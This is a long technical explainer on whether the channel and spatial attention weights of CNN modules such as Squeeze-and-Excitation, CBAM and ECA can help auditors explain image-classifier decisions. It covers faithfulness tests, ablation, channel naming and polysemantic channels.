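# Channel and spatial attention weights as tools for auditing neural network decisions

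## What are channel and spatial attention weights, and what would an auditor want from them?

Channel and spatial attention weights are numbers that some convolutional neural networks compute anew for each image and use to scale their intermediate results. A channel weight multiplies the whole output of one learned filter, while a spatial map holds one multiplier for each position in the image. In the standard designs, every multiplier lies between 0 and 1. The best-known modules that compute these weights are the Squeeze-and-Excitation (SE) block of 2017 and the Convolutional Block Attention Module (CBAM) of 2018. Engineers add them to networks because they raise accuracy while adding little computation. Researchers still build on these modules; *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026), for example, starts from the SE block.

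The rest of such a network is hard to inspect. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25.6 million learned numbers, and few of them mean anything to a person on their own. An auditor most wants to know what a given decision depended on. An attention weight seems to show this because it is a value between 0 and 1 attached to a recognisable part of the network, but whether it does depends on what the modules compute and what the audit needs.

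### From image to class scores

A colour image enters a convolutional network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small filters across these grids. At each position a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its own learned numbers, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, so that the new grid holds high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. Each of these new grids is a feature map, or channel. If the input has channels $x^1, x^2, \dots$ and filter $c$ has one small kernel $v_c^s$ for each of them, the layer computes

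$$u_c = \sum_s v_c^s * x^s,$$

where $*$ stands for the sliding multiplication. A simple non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, follows most convolutions.

Networks stack many such layers, and the grids become coarser and the channels more numerous with depth. ResNet-50 turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 channels of 56 by 56 positions in its first stage and 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 positions in its last. It then averages each of these 2,048 channels over its grid, and a final linear layer combines the averages into one score per class. The decision is the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, and it measures how close the decision was.

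In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its own input, so information can pass around a block as well as through it.

### The Squeeze-and-Excitation block

In *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017) proposed a small unit that rescales each channel by its own single number.

The "squeeze" averages each channel over its $H \times W$ positions:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{H W} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{W} u_c(i,j).$$

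The "excitation" passes the list of averages $z$ through two small layers and a sigmoid, the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \sigma\big(W_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big).$$

The block then multiplies every position of channel $c$ by the channel weight $s_c$, so that its output is $s_c u_c$.

The matrix $W_1$ shrinks the $C$ averages to $C/r$ numbers, and $W_2$ expands them back to $C$. Hu and colleagues settled on $r = 16$. In the first stage of ResNet-50, each SE block therefore reduces 256 averages to 16 numbers and expands those into 256 channel weights. The network has one SE block in each of its 16 residual blocks, so an auditor who recorded every channel weight would have 15,104 numbers per image. The blocks add about 2.5 million parameters and 0.26 per cent more computation. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 object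 classes, they reduced the share of photographs whose top-scoring class was wrong from 23.30 to 22.28 per cent.

The average $z_c$ discards location, so a small patch of strong response and a faint response over the whole image can give the same value. The bottleneck mixes the averages of all channels, so $s_c$ also depends on the other channels. A channel that responds to stripes may get a high weight because another channel responded to grass. In a ResNet, $s_c$ scales only what a residual block adds to its input, so a weight of 0 would remove the addition to that channel and leave the channel's input values unchanged.

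### CBAM and two later designs

Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, kept the idea of channel weights and added a spatial map. Their channel step summarises each channel twice, by its average and by its maximum, sends both lists through the same small two-layer network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and adds the results before the sigmoid:

$$M_c(F) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{AvgPool}(F)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{MaxPool}(F))\big).$$

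The maximum picks up a strong response in one small place, which an average would dilute. After the module has rescaled the channels, giving $F'$, the spatial step pools in the other direction. At each position it takes the average and the maximum across all channels, which gives two grids, and runs a single 7 by 7 convolution over the pair:

$$M_s(F') = \sigma\big(f^{7\times7}([\mathrm{AvgPool}(F'); \mathrm{MaxPool}(F')])\big).$$

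Every channel at position $(i,j)$ then receives the same multiplier, so the module multiplies each value by one channel weight and one entry of the spatial map. In their own runs of ResNet-50, Woo and colleagues measured an ImageNet error of 24.56 per cent without any module, 23.14 with SE blocks and 22.66 with CBAM.

"CBAM: Convolutional Block Attention Module" describes the channel step as learning "what" to attend to and the spatial step as learning "where". The description of the spatial step is fair but incomplete. The step receives only two numbers per position, both pooled across channels. This pooling removes the identity of the channels, so a high value in the spatial map marks a position but doesn't identify the pattern found there.

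*ECA-Net* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes two later ways of computing channel weights. In ECA, a one-dimensional convolution with no bottleneck computes each channel's weight from the averages of only a few neighbouring channels. Wang and colleagues objected that the SE bottleneck "destroys the direct correspondence between channel and its weight". Their concern was accuracy, but the loss of that correspondence matters to an auditor too. The paper also tests a version with no learned parameters, in which each weight is the sigmoid of the channel's own average. This version raised accuracy from 75.20 to 76.00 per cent, compared with 76.71 for the full SE block, so part of the benefit of channel attention does not depend on learning which channels matter.

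SimAM, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SimAM*, derived from ideas about spatial suppression in the brain, gives every position in every channel its own multiplier by a fixed formula. For a value $t$ in a channel with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and a small constant $\lambda$, the multiplier works out as

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{4(v+\lambda)} + \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Yang and colleagues call the quantity inside the sigmoid the neuron's importance. It measures how far the neuron's value is from its channel's average, without reference to any class. Because the squared term cannot be negative, the multiplier never falls below about 0.62.

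The range from 0 to 1 is a convention. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of these modules, describes one called GCT that uses the tanh function and adds the unscaled input back, so its effective multiplier runs from 0 to 2. An auditor has to know how the network applies a raw weight to tell even whether it strengthens or weakens the input.

### Learned parameters and transformer attention

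The word "weight" has two other common uses in machine learning, and both invite confusion here.

Most practitioners use "weights" to mean a network's parameters, the learned numbers in its filters and in the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. After training, these stay the same for every image. The network computes channel weights and spatial maps from the parameters and the input image, so they can change with each image. An auditor can list the parameters without running the network, but must run it on a chosen image to see a channel weight.

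The other use comes from transformers, the architecture behind large language models and many recent vision systems. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and gives each patch three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one patch with the keys of all patches, turns the results into positive numbers that sum to 1 by means of the softmax function, and uses those numbers to form a weighted average of the value vectors:

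$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Guo and colleagues write both kinds of attention in one general form, in which one function generates attention from the input and a second applies it. The weights have different effects, though, because transformer attention moves information from one patch to another while an SE block scales each channel in place.

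Softmax attention weights and sigmoid channel weights also differ in how they relate to one another. Softmax weights sum to 1, so raising one score lowers the other weights, whereas each sigmoid weight depends only on its own score. For raw scores of 2, 2 and −2, softmax gives weights of about 0.50, 0.50 and 0.01, and the sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.88 and 0.12. If the second score rises to 4, the first softmax weight drops to 0.12, but the first sigmoid weight stays at 0.88. Hu and colleagues chose the sigmoid so that the network could emphasise many channels at once. A channel weight of 0.9 is therefore not a share of a total, and all 256 weights in a block can be near 1 together. Findings about whether transformer attention explains a model's output do not carry over to channel weights without a separate argument.

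### Why people read the weights as explanations

The idea that these weights measure importance comes from the papers that introduced the modules. Roy, Navab and Wachinger (2018), in *Concurrent Spatial and Channel 'Squeeze & Excitation' in Fully Convolutional Networks*, adapted SE blocks to networks that outline organs and brain structures in medical scans. They wrote that the activation of the sigmoid "indicates the importance" of its channel, and they made a parallel claim for each position of a spatial map. Hu and colleagues had already referred to "feature importance values" in their conclusion, although they proposed using them for pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting channels. *Achieving 3D Attention via Triplet Squeeze and Excitation Block* (2025) still describes each component of the SE vector as the channel's "importance relative to other channels", even though the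 sigmoid was chosen so that channels would not compete.

This language has a reasonable basis, because the network does multiply by these numbers. A heat map computed afterwards is an outside estimate of what mattered, whereas a channel weight is part of the calculation that produced the decision, and reading it requires no extra computation. If a network turns one channel up and another down, it seems natural to suppose that the first counted for more.

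Roy and colleagues do not test that supposition. On brain scans, they found that channel weights raised the overlap between a U-Net's outlines and those of human annotators from 0.763 to 0.825 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that channel and spatial weights together raised it to 0.843. This is good evidence that the modules improve accuracy, but it doesn't establish whether the size of a channel's weight measures that channel's importance, because a module can improve a network by any kind of useful rescaling.

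Sun, Darbehani and colleagues (2020), also working on medical images, drew the opposite conclusion in *SAUNet*. They designed a heart-segmentation network to be interpretable and included an SE module, but wrote that SE modules "do not offer an obvious method of interpretability". They kept the module for performance and relied on a separate spatial map to show what the network had picked out. They, too, gave no experiment to support their claim about SE modules. Their reason was probably practical, since a spatial map can be laid over the scan, unlike a list of several hundred channel weights.

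Some papers on networks with attention modules use a separate method to produce their visual explanations. Woo and colleagues supported their account of what CBAM does with heat maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which regions raised a class score. They did not show the module's own spatial maps in that comparison. *MSRANetV2* (Sarkar, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2025) describes its colorectal tissue classifier, which contains SE blocks, as interpretable, but its explanations are also Grad-CAM maps. A reader could easily think that the attention module had supplied the explanation.

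### What an audit asks of an explanation

Auditing a classifier means examining whether its decisions depend on what they should, in a way that someone else can check. A legal duty, a purchase or an engineer's suspicion may prompt an audit. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) study classifiers that sort maps of semiconductor wafers by defect pattern, such as a scratch or a ring at the edge. They argue that an explanation must help engineers verify that a classifier relies on real evidence of a defect and not on spurious expectations about position. High accuracy on the test set is not enough to establish this if the test set contains the same coincidences as the training data.

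For that purpose an explanation needs faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the network's output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have either property without the other. If a network relies on a scanner's label in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful explanation looks absurd, but it is the one an auditor needs. A neat highlight over the lung would look better and would hide the fault. *AgroVisNet* (2026), on a classifier of plant diseases, states, "A plausible-looking map is not itself evidence of faithfulness."

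Researchers usually measure faithfulness by ablation, which means removing or fixing part of the network or its input and recording how the output changes. *Soft-CAM* (2025) ablates the input by dividing the image into 33-by-33-pixel patches, ranking them by the importance the explanation assigns, and covering the highest-ranked patches one by one. It records the fall in the network's confidence after each step, and a steep early fall counts as a sign of faithfulness. *CAMAL* (2026) adds the reverse test, restoring pixels in order of importance, which should make confidence rise quickly.

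*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) reports a case where such a test contradicted a visual impression. Grad-CAM++ drew compact maps that followed the fingers closely, while plain Grad-CAM drew looser maps that covered the whole hand and some of the surroundings. The looser maps were more faithful, although the compact ones look more like an explanation. When the network received only the region marked by the compact maps, its confidence fell by 97.40 per cent on average. This result applies to the two kinds of heat map, not to the weights of any attention module.

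Ablation can also mislead, because a half-covered image is unlike anything in the training data and some of the fall in confidence may come from the covering itself. When Jia and colleagues blurred the masked regions instead of filling them with zeros, their ranking of network families by faithfulness reversed. One of those families contained CBAM, but they scored Grad-CAM maps for it, so their figures do not measure the faithfulness of CBAM's weights.

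An auditor can choose among several ablations inside the network, each testing something different. Setting a channel's attention weight to 1 removes the module's effect on that channel but keeps its signal, while setting the channel to zero removes both. Retraining without a module tests how well the network can learn without it. Hu and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with SE blocks in only one stage at a time and found errors of 23.03, 23.04 and 22.68 per cent for the three stages tried, against 22.28 per cent with SE blocks throughout. These results help an engineer decide where to put the blocks, but they cannot show what a finished network relied on when it classified a particular photograph.

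### Five tests for an attention weight

An internal quantity counts as a handle if an auditor can read it to learn what drives a decision, or edit it to change the decision predictably. For channel weights and spatial maps, this requirement divides into five narrower ones.

1. The weight varies with the decision. A number that comes out the same for every image carries no information about any one of them. A number that changes with the lighting and stays put when the class changes is little better.

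2. Its channel can be named. "Channel 117 has weight 0.93" is of no use until someone has established which pattern channel 117 responds to, and whether it responds to only one. In a spatial map the position serves as the name, with the reservation that after many layers each position draws on an area of the image much wider than its own cell.

3. The weight tracks contribution, the part of a class score or margin that is due to one channel or position. A large multiplier on a channel with almost no response adds almost nothing. Later layers may also count a strongly weighted channel against the winning class.

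4. The weight is not an arbitrary choice among equivalent networks. Suppose training had produced a network in which the responses of one channel were twice as large and its channel weights half as large. The products would be the same, and so would every decision, but an auditor reading the weights would report that the channel mattered half as much.

5. Editing the weight has a predictable effect. Imagine an auditor who finds a channel that responds to a spurious feature, one that goes with the right answer in the training data without being a sound reason for it. Lowering the channel's weight should weaken the decisions that rested on that feature and leave the others roughly as they were, and the auditor should be able to say in advance how far.

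Different audits need different tests. The fifth, for example, is needed to correct a fault but not to explain a single decision. A weight may also pass one test and fail another. A channel weight that stays near 1 on every image fails the first test, but setting it to 0 might change many decisions.

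## How do the weights vary across classes, images and layers?

A channel weight can inform an auditor about a decision only if it changes when the decision changes. The evidence comes mostly from plots that attention-module designers made of their own networks. Nearly all of these networks were ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet between 2017 and 2021. The plots describe only those networks, and their results sometimes conflict.

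### Four classes in one ResNet-50

*Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* was the first paper to study how the weights vary. Hu and colleagues took a ResNet-50 with SE blocks and chose four ImageNet classes that differ in meaning and appearance: goldfish, pug, plane and cliff. They ran fifty validation images of each class through the network and averaged the channel weights by class. They then plotted these averages for fifty channels per block, with the average over all 1,000 classes for reference. They concentrated on the last SE block of each stage. The residual blocks begin at stage 2 and are labelled by stage and position, so SE_4_6 is the sixth block of stage 4.

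In SE_2_3, at the end of the first group of residual blocks, each channel gets almost the same weight for all four classes. By SE_4_6 and SE_5_1, the same channel gets clearly different weights for different classes. Hu and colleagues connected this with earlier findings that the first layers of a network respond to general patterns and later layers to more specific ones.

The trend stops in the last stage. Most weights in SE_5_2 are close to 1. In SE_5_3, the final block, the classes share one pattern of high and low weights and differ only by a modest change in scale, which the following classifier could compensate for.

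In this network, the end of stage 4 and the start of stage 5 are the places to look for weights that depend on the class. The test was easy, though, because a pug and a cliff have little in common. An auditor is more likely to ask why the network mistook a pug for another small dog. The fifty sampled channels also make up a smaller share of the deeper layers, about a fifth of the 256 channels in SE_2_3 but only one in forty of the 2,048 in each block of stage 5. Hu and colleagues judged the separation by eye and did not quantify it.

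### Constant weights and weights near 1

Suppose that a channel gets the same weight $k$ on every image. Because convolution is linear,

$$k\,u_c = k\sum_s v_c^s * x^s = \sum_s (k\,v_c^s) * x^s,$$

so an engineer could multiply the filter's learned numbers by $k$, delete the weight and leave every output of the network as it was. A constant weight is in effect one more parameter. It may matter a good deal to accuracy, but it takes the same value for a correct decision and for a mistake and can't help to explain either.

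In the early blocks, the average weights are nearly the same for every class. The weights may still not be constant, because they could vary with brightness or blur, which occur in every class.

A weight of 1 leaves its channel unchanged. The difference that the block makes to a channel is

$$s_c u_c - u_c = -(1-s_c)\,u_c,$$

so a weight of 0.98 takes away 2 per cent of the channel and does nothing else. Someone who read 0.98 as a sign of great importance would mark most of the 2,048 channels in SE_5_2 as important, in a block that hardly alters its input. The sigmoid also flattens at this end of its range. Its slope is $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 and about 0.02 at 0.98, so a change in the raw score that would visibly move a middling weight barely moves a saturated one.

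The shared pattern in SE_5_3 causes a different problem. If the weights for two classes differ only by a factor common to all channels, the channels rank in the same order for both. The ten most heavily weighted channels would then be the same for a goldfish as for a plane.

Hu and colleagues suspected from these patterns that the last SE blocks contributed little, and an ablation supported this: removing the blocks of the last stage raised the top-5 error on ImageNet by less than 0.1 percentage points. (Top-5 error is the share of images whose true class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.) By comparison, adding SE blocks throughout ResNet-50 had lowered this error from 7.48 to 6.62 per cent. The three blocks of the last stage produce 6,144 of the network's 15,104 channel weights, so about two fifths of the weights an auditor would record for each image come from blocks that can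 be removed with little loss of accuracy. This is awkward for any method that reads a single late block, as one heat-map technique discussed later does.

SE_5_1 was among the blocks removed, although its weights did depend on the class. A weight can therefore follow the class closely in a block that adds little to accuracy. The implications for individual decisions are harder to judge, because Hu and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the network after the removal. If they did, other layers may have compensated for the missing blocks. Many changes in the top predicted class would also leave top-5 error unchanged.

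### Differences between images of the same class

For two of the four classes, goldfish and plane, Hu and colleagues also plotted the standard deviation of each weight across images. The weights varied within a class as well as between classes, and particularly in the later layers. An auditor needs to know how the two kinds of variation compare. For the weight $s_c$ of one channel and the class $y$, the total variance splits exactly into two parts:

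$$\mathrm{Var}(s_c) = \mathrm{Var}_y\big(\mathbb{E}[s_c \mid y]\big) + \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{Var}(s_c \mid y)\big].$$

The variation in a channel's weight has two parts: the spread of the class averages and the average spread among images of one class. The published plots partly show both but not their ratio, which determines how much one image's weight can reveal about its class. For example, a channel might have an average weight of 0.5 for one class and 0.6 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each. A plot of averages would clearly show the gap, but if the weights are normally distributed, an auditor who guessed the class from a single weight, with 0.55 as the dividing line, would be wrong 31 per cent of the time.

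If a channel's weight differed within a class, for example between planes in the air and planes on a runway, that would be a hint that the network processes the two differently. But differences between class averages may also come from the background, which weakens the evidence for class-specific weights. Planes tend to appear against sky and goldfish in water, and the SE block averages each channel over the whole image, so a large background can affect the average more than a small object does.

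A standard channel weight is the same everywhere in an image because it is computed from averages over all positions. A picture of a pug beside a fish tank therefore gives one list of weights for the pug, the tank and the wall. *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* treats this as a defect and computes a separate weight for each channel in each region of the image, where a region may be a grid square or a patch of similar colour. Although averaging discards location, it helps classification. When Hu and colleagues removed it and computed the weights at each position only from local values, the share of images whose top-scoring class was wrong rose from 22.28 to 22.93 per cent, compared with 23.30 per cent with no module.

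### SE and ECA weights side by side

Wang and colleagues made similar plots for two versions of ResNet-50, one with SE blocks and one with their own ECA modules. They chose four classes at random (hammerhead shark, ambulance, medicine chest and butternut squash) and averaged the weights over all the validation images in each class. In stages 2 and 3, each module's weights were nearly the same for all four classes, as in the earlier study.

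In the second to fifth blocks of stage 4, which Hu and colleagues had not discussed, most SE weights lay near 0.5 and differed little between classes. It would be a mistake to read 0.5 as "moderately important". It is the value of the sigmoid at zero, and in an SE block without bias terms (constants added to each layer's sums) it appears whenever the bottleneck is inactive. If every entry of $W_1 z$ is negative, the ReLU turns them all into zeros, and then

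$$s = \sigma(W_2 \cdot 0) = 0.5$$

for every channel at once. The block halves all its channels alike and favours none of them. Wang and colleagues did not look into whether this is what happened in their network, and small raw scores that fail to cancel exactly would look much the same on a plot.

The two studies disagree about the last stage. Wang and colleagues describe the weights there as more class-specific than in earlier stages, while Hu and colleagues found SE_5_2 saturated and SE_5_3 nearly the same for all classes. Both studies used the same architecture and data, but they examined different classes and used different training settings. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) in batches of 256. Hu and colleagues used batches of 1,024 in their main experiments and trained for about 300 epochs in their ablations. Any of these differences might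 explain the disagreement. An auditor therefore cannot rely on published results to identify which blocks of an SE-ResNet-50 carry information about the class, and has to measure this on the network being audited.

ECA weights differed more between classes than SE weights did, in both stage 4 and stage 5. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign of "better discriminative ability", again based only on the plots. An auditor gains less from this than the quote suggests. All the ECA modules in a ResNet-50 have about 80 parameters in total, and every channel within a module shares the same few. When the weights differ between two classes, it is because the average responses of neighbouring channels differ, and the auditor could have read those averages directly.

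### Strong channels with low weights

Besides the evidence on whether weights vary, there is evidence on what low weights are associated with, and it conflicts with the usual interpretation of them.

Ruan, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Context Transform Block*, compared the inputs of SE blocks with their outputs. For the first SE block of each stage in a ResNet-50, they averaged each channel's pooled response $z_c$ and weight $s_c$ over the ImageNet validation set, then sorted the channels by pooled response. The response can be negative because the block sits before the ReLU at the end of its residual unit. Channels with large positive or large negative average responses tended to get lower weights than channels with averages near zero.

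Their explanation was that channels with extreme responses are "trivial" and probably noisy, and that the SE block keeps them from dominating the layers that follow. They did not remove any of these channels to test whether the network needed them. The plots are equally consistent with the block scaling down any channel that responds strongly, whether or not it is useful.

On that account, a low weight is not evidence that a channel is unimportant, and may even be a sign that it is important. The next layer receives the product of the weight and the response. If one channel has an average response of 2.0 and a weight of 0.3, and another has an average response of 0.2 and a weight of 0.6, their averages after scaling are 0.60 and 0.12, so the first channel passes on five times the signal with half the weight.

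A follow-up by a partly overlapping team made the relationship explicit. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian Context Transformer*, replaced the learned layers of the SE block with a fixed formula. (The module is also abbreviated GCT, but it is not the tanh-based GCT described earlier.) The formula first expresses each channel's pooled response as a distance from the mean of all channels, in standard deviations, $\hat z_c = (z_c-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ now stands for the standard deviation and not for the sigmoid. It then sets the weight to

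$$g_c = e^{-\hat z_c^2/2c^2},$$

where the constant $c$ in the exponent is 2 in their preferred version. A channel with an average response gets a weight of 1, and the weight falls as the response becomes more unusual. If the mean $\mu$ happens to be zero, the figures work out as follows:

| Distance from the mean (standard deviations) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
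| Average response after scaling (same units) | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 0.97 |

The channel with the highest weight has an average response of zero, while the channel with the strongest signal after scaling has a weight of 0.61. An average of zero can hide strong positive and negative responses that cancel out, so the first channel may still be active. The formula contains no learned parameters and no information about classes, yet it raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.15 to 77.51 per cent, compared with 77.18 for SE blocks. On an older network, BN-Inception, it did slightly worse than SE.

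The 2021 paper also narrows the earlier finding. Ruan and colleagues saw what they call a possible negative relation between weight and distance from the mean in two of the four SE blocks they plotted. Other blocks showed it only partly. In the second block of stage 4, the weight tended to fall as the response rose, so channels with strongly negative averages got high weights. ECA weights either only rose or only fell as the response increased. A low weight therefore means different things in different blocks. The two papers share a lead author, so the pattern still lacks an independent check.

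Both papers compare channels after averaging over thousands of images. They show that channels that typically respond strongly also tend to have low weights, at least in some blocks. These averages do not show whether a given channel's weight drops on the images where that channel responds unusually strongly, which is the relevant question for a single decision.

### Evidence from 2025

The most recent measurements come from medical imaging. Martins, Coimbra and Renna (2025), in *Multifractal Recalibration of Neural Networks for Medical Imaging Segmentation*, studied channel attention in U-Nets, networks that label every pixel of an image. A U-Net's encoder shrinks the image into progressively coarser grids, and its decoder rebuilds the outline. Skip connections carry fine-grained channels from the encoder directly to the decoder. Martins and colleagues trained U-Nets on photographs of skin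 lesions, endoscopy images and breast ultrasound scans, and compared several modules that compute channel weights from different statistics of each channel.

Martins and colleagues found that the weights did not become more specialised with depth in the encoder, which they attributed to the skip connections. They also found little sign that the modules learn to filter out uninformative channels, which most papers say is their purpose. How well a module worked seemed to depend instead on how much its weights varied from image to image, and a certain range of variation was desirable.

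This is compatible with the results for stage 4 of the ImageNet classifiers, because outlining a lesion is a different task from choosing among 1,000 classes, and the deepest layers of a U-Net do not have to carry all the information needed to produce the output. But the progression from general to class-specific weights that *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* reported cannot be assumed for a network with a different architecture or task.

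No comparable measurements from 2025 or 2026 were found for newer image classifiers with SE blocks, and none of the studies above examines CBAM's spatial maps, which come up again in the comparison with Grad-CAM. An auditor can measure the channel weights of a particular network with little computation. One forward pass per image records every channel weight, and a few hundred images from each class at issue would give the variance within and between classes.

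## Can an auditor say what a weighted channel represents?

Suppose an SE block multiplies channel 217 by 0.8 while a network classifies a photograph as a lighthouse. This weight describes part of the computation, but it helps explain the decision only if the auditor knows which pattern channel 217 responds to. A channel that responds to towers would support the decision, while one that responds to open sea might point to a spurious feature. Without knowing what the channel responds to, the auditor can't tell these cases apart, even if its weight differs clearly between classes.

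An SE block in a ResNet scales only what a residual block adds to its input. This addition may respond to different patterns from the sum that later layers receive, so the auditor also needs to identify what the channel represents in the addition rather than in the sum.

### Matching channels to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming of channels. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, in which people had marked more than 1,000 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each channel $k$, they chose a threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the whole collection. They enlarged the channel's coarse grid to the size of the image and marked the region $M_k$ where it exceeded the threshold. They then compared this region with the region $L_c$ that people had marked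 for a concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}.$$

The sums include only images that have labels of the relevant kind. This "intersection over union" is 1 when the two regions coincide and 0 when they never overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector of a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and named the channel after its highest-scoring concept.

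That bar is low, since two regions of equal area need to share only about 8 per cent of that area to pass. The strict threshold on the channel partly explains this. A channel that exceeds its threshold at 0.5 per cent of positions can score at most 0.1 for a concept that covers 5 per cent of them, even if every strong response falls on the concept. Still, a channel named "dog" may not respond to most dogs, and may respond to things other than dogs. It may also pass the bar for several other concepts, which the procedure discards.

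Bau and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the automatic names by showing raters the image patches that most activated each channel of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to classify places. In the last convolutional layer, the raters agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of 256 channels and accepted the automatic name for 71 per cent of those 194, which is about 138 channels, or 54 per cent of the layer. The same calculation for the first layer gives only 21 of 96 channels, because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

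*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) casts doubt on the method of matching channels to concepts. It notes that even in a ResNet, the network with the most named concepts, only a small fraction of channels score above 0.04 for any concept. It also argues that a match does not establish what the channel does, since removing the channel might not change how the network handles that concept.

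Bau and colleagues tested AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet without SE blocks or CBAM, so their figures may not hold for networks that contain these attention modules. The names they gave channels also describe only each channel's strongest positive responses. In an SE-ResNet, strongly negative averages can affect the channel weight as much as positive ones, and the name doesn't describe what caused the negative ones.

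### Examples, altered images and ablation

An auditor can also look at the images that excite a channel most and describe what they have in common. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a reason to be cautious about how researchers usually test such descriptions. In these tests, a person sees images that excite a channel strongly and images that excite it least, then picks which of two new images also excites it strongly. In earlier work, people chose correctly 83 per cent of the time for ResNet-50.

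Colin and colleagues replaced the examples that strongly excite the channel with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about it. Over 2,480 trials, 62 participants scored 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They could apparently rule out the wrong answer by learning what the channel does not respond to. By this measure, about 10 of the 33 points above chance in the original result may not reflect any understanding of the channel.

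Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set a much higher standard for saying what a channel represents. They gave seven kinds of evidence that certain channels in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves. They collected the images that excite each channel, generated artificial images to excite it as much as possible, tested it on drawn curves at many angles, and rotated natural examples until it stopped responding. They also examined the parameters that build each detector and the later channels that use it, and wrote a replacement by hand that behaved much like the original. They concede that even this evidence does not fully rule out a rare second trigger. An SE-ResNet-50 has so many weighted channels that an auditor could study only a few this thoroughly.

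An easier check is to change one thing in an image. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. The paper tests learned features rather than channels, but the same test would work for a channel. If "stripes" is the right name, the channel's response should rise when the stripes appear and stay about the same when the beak changes. A match on ordinary photographs is weaker evidence, because striped birds may share a habitat and the channel could be responding to the background.

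Naming the pattern a channel detects does not prove that the network uses the channel. Ablation tests this by setting the channel to zero and checking which decisions change, but it does not identify the pattern. If the goldfish score falls, for example, the channel might respond to orange scales, fins or aquarium glass. An auditor therefore needs to combine ablation with one of the other methods.

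### Channels that respond to unrelated things

Some channels are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one concept, so no single name is right for them. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, which responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflower.

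Hesse and colleagues looked for channels that mattered to the scores of at least two classes. Such a channel may simply detect something the classes share, as a fur detector would for two breeds of dog. To exclude these cases, they measured, for each class, how much each channel in the preceding layer contributed to the channel's response. If the two classes excite the channel through different inputs, it probably detects two different things. For channel 1660, the contributions for clocks and cauliflower had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 means the same proportions. The team treated anything below 0.5 as polysemantic, so the channel only just met their definition, but the images that excite it leave little doubt that it detects two different things.

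The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has channels by letting several features share a channel. Sharing causes little interference when the features rarely appear together, as with cauliflowers and digital clocks in photographs.

For a single decision, an auditor can often resolve the ambiguity by looking at the photograph. Summaries over many images are harder to interpret. An average weight of 0.9 on channel 1660 would not show whether the network had relied on clocks or cauliflower, and lowering the weight to suppress one would also suppress the other.

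Hesse and colleagues managed to split such channels in two without changing the network's output. On images from the first class, the first new channel had on average 114 per cent of the original response and the second had −9 per cent. On images from the second class, the figures were −21 and 125 per cent. This helps to identify what the channel saw, but it does not rescue the channel weight. If a channel's response is the sum of a clock part $a$ and a cauliflower part $b$, then

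$$s\,(a+b) = s\,a + s\,b,$$

and both parts get the same weight.

An auditor could at least automatically find the channels whose labels are doubtful. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes sorting the examples that activate a unit into two groups and scoring how much the groups differ in meaning. A high score would suggest that the auditor shouldn't rely on a single label for that unit.

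### Directions and sparse features

A concept may also spread across several channels. Researchers then describe it as a direction, meaning a particular combination of channel responses. Take two channels $u_1$ and $u_2$, and suppose that later layers read concept A from $u_1+u_2$ and concept B from $u_1-u_2$. If an SE block gives the channels weights of 0.9 and 0.5, the reading for concept A becomes

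$$0.9\,u_1 + 0.5\,u_2 = 0.7\,(u_1+u_2) + 0.2\,(u_1-u_2).$$

Concept A keeps 0.7 of its original strength, with some of concept B mixed in. The channel weights, 0.9 and 0.5, are not the weights of either concept, and an auditor who named the two channels separately would miss both concepts.

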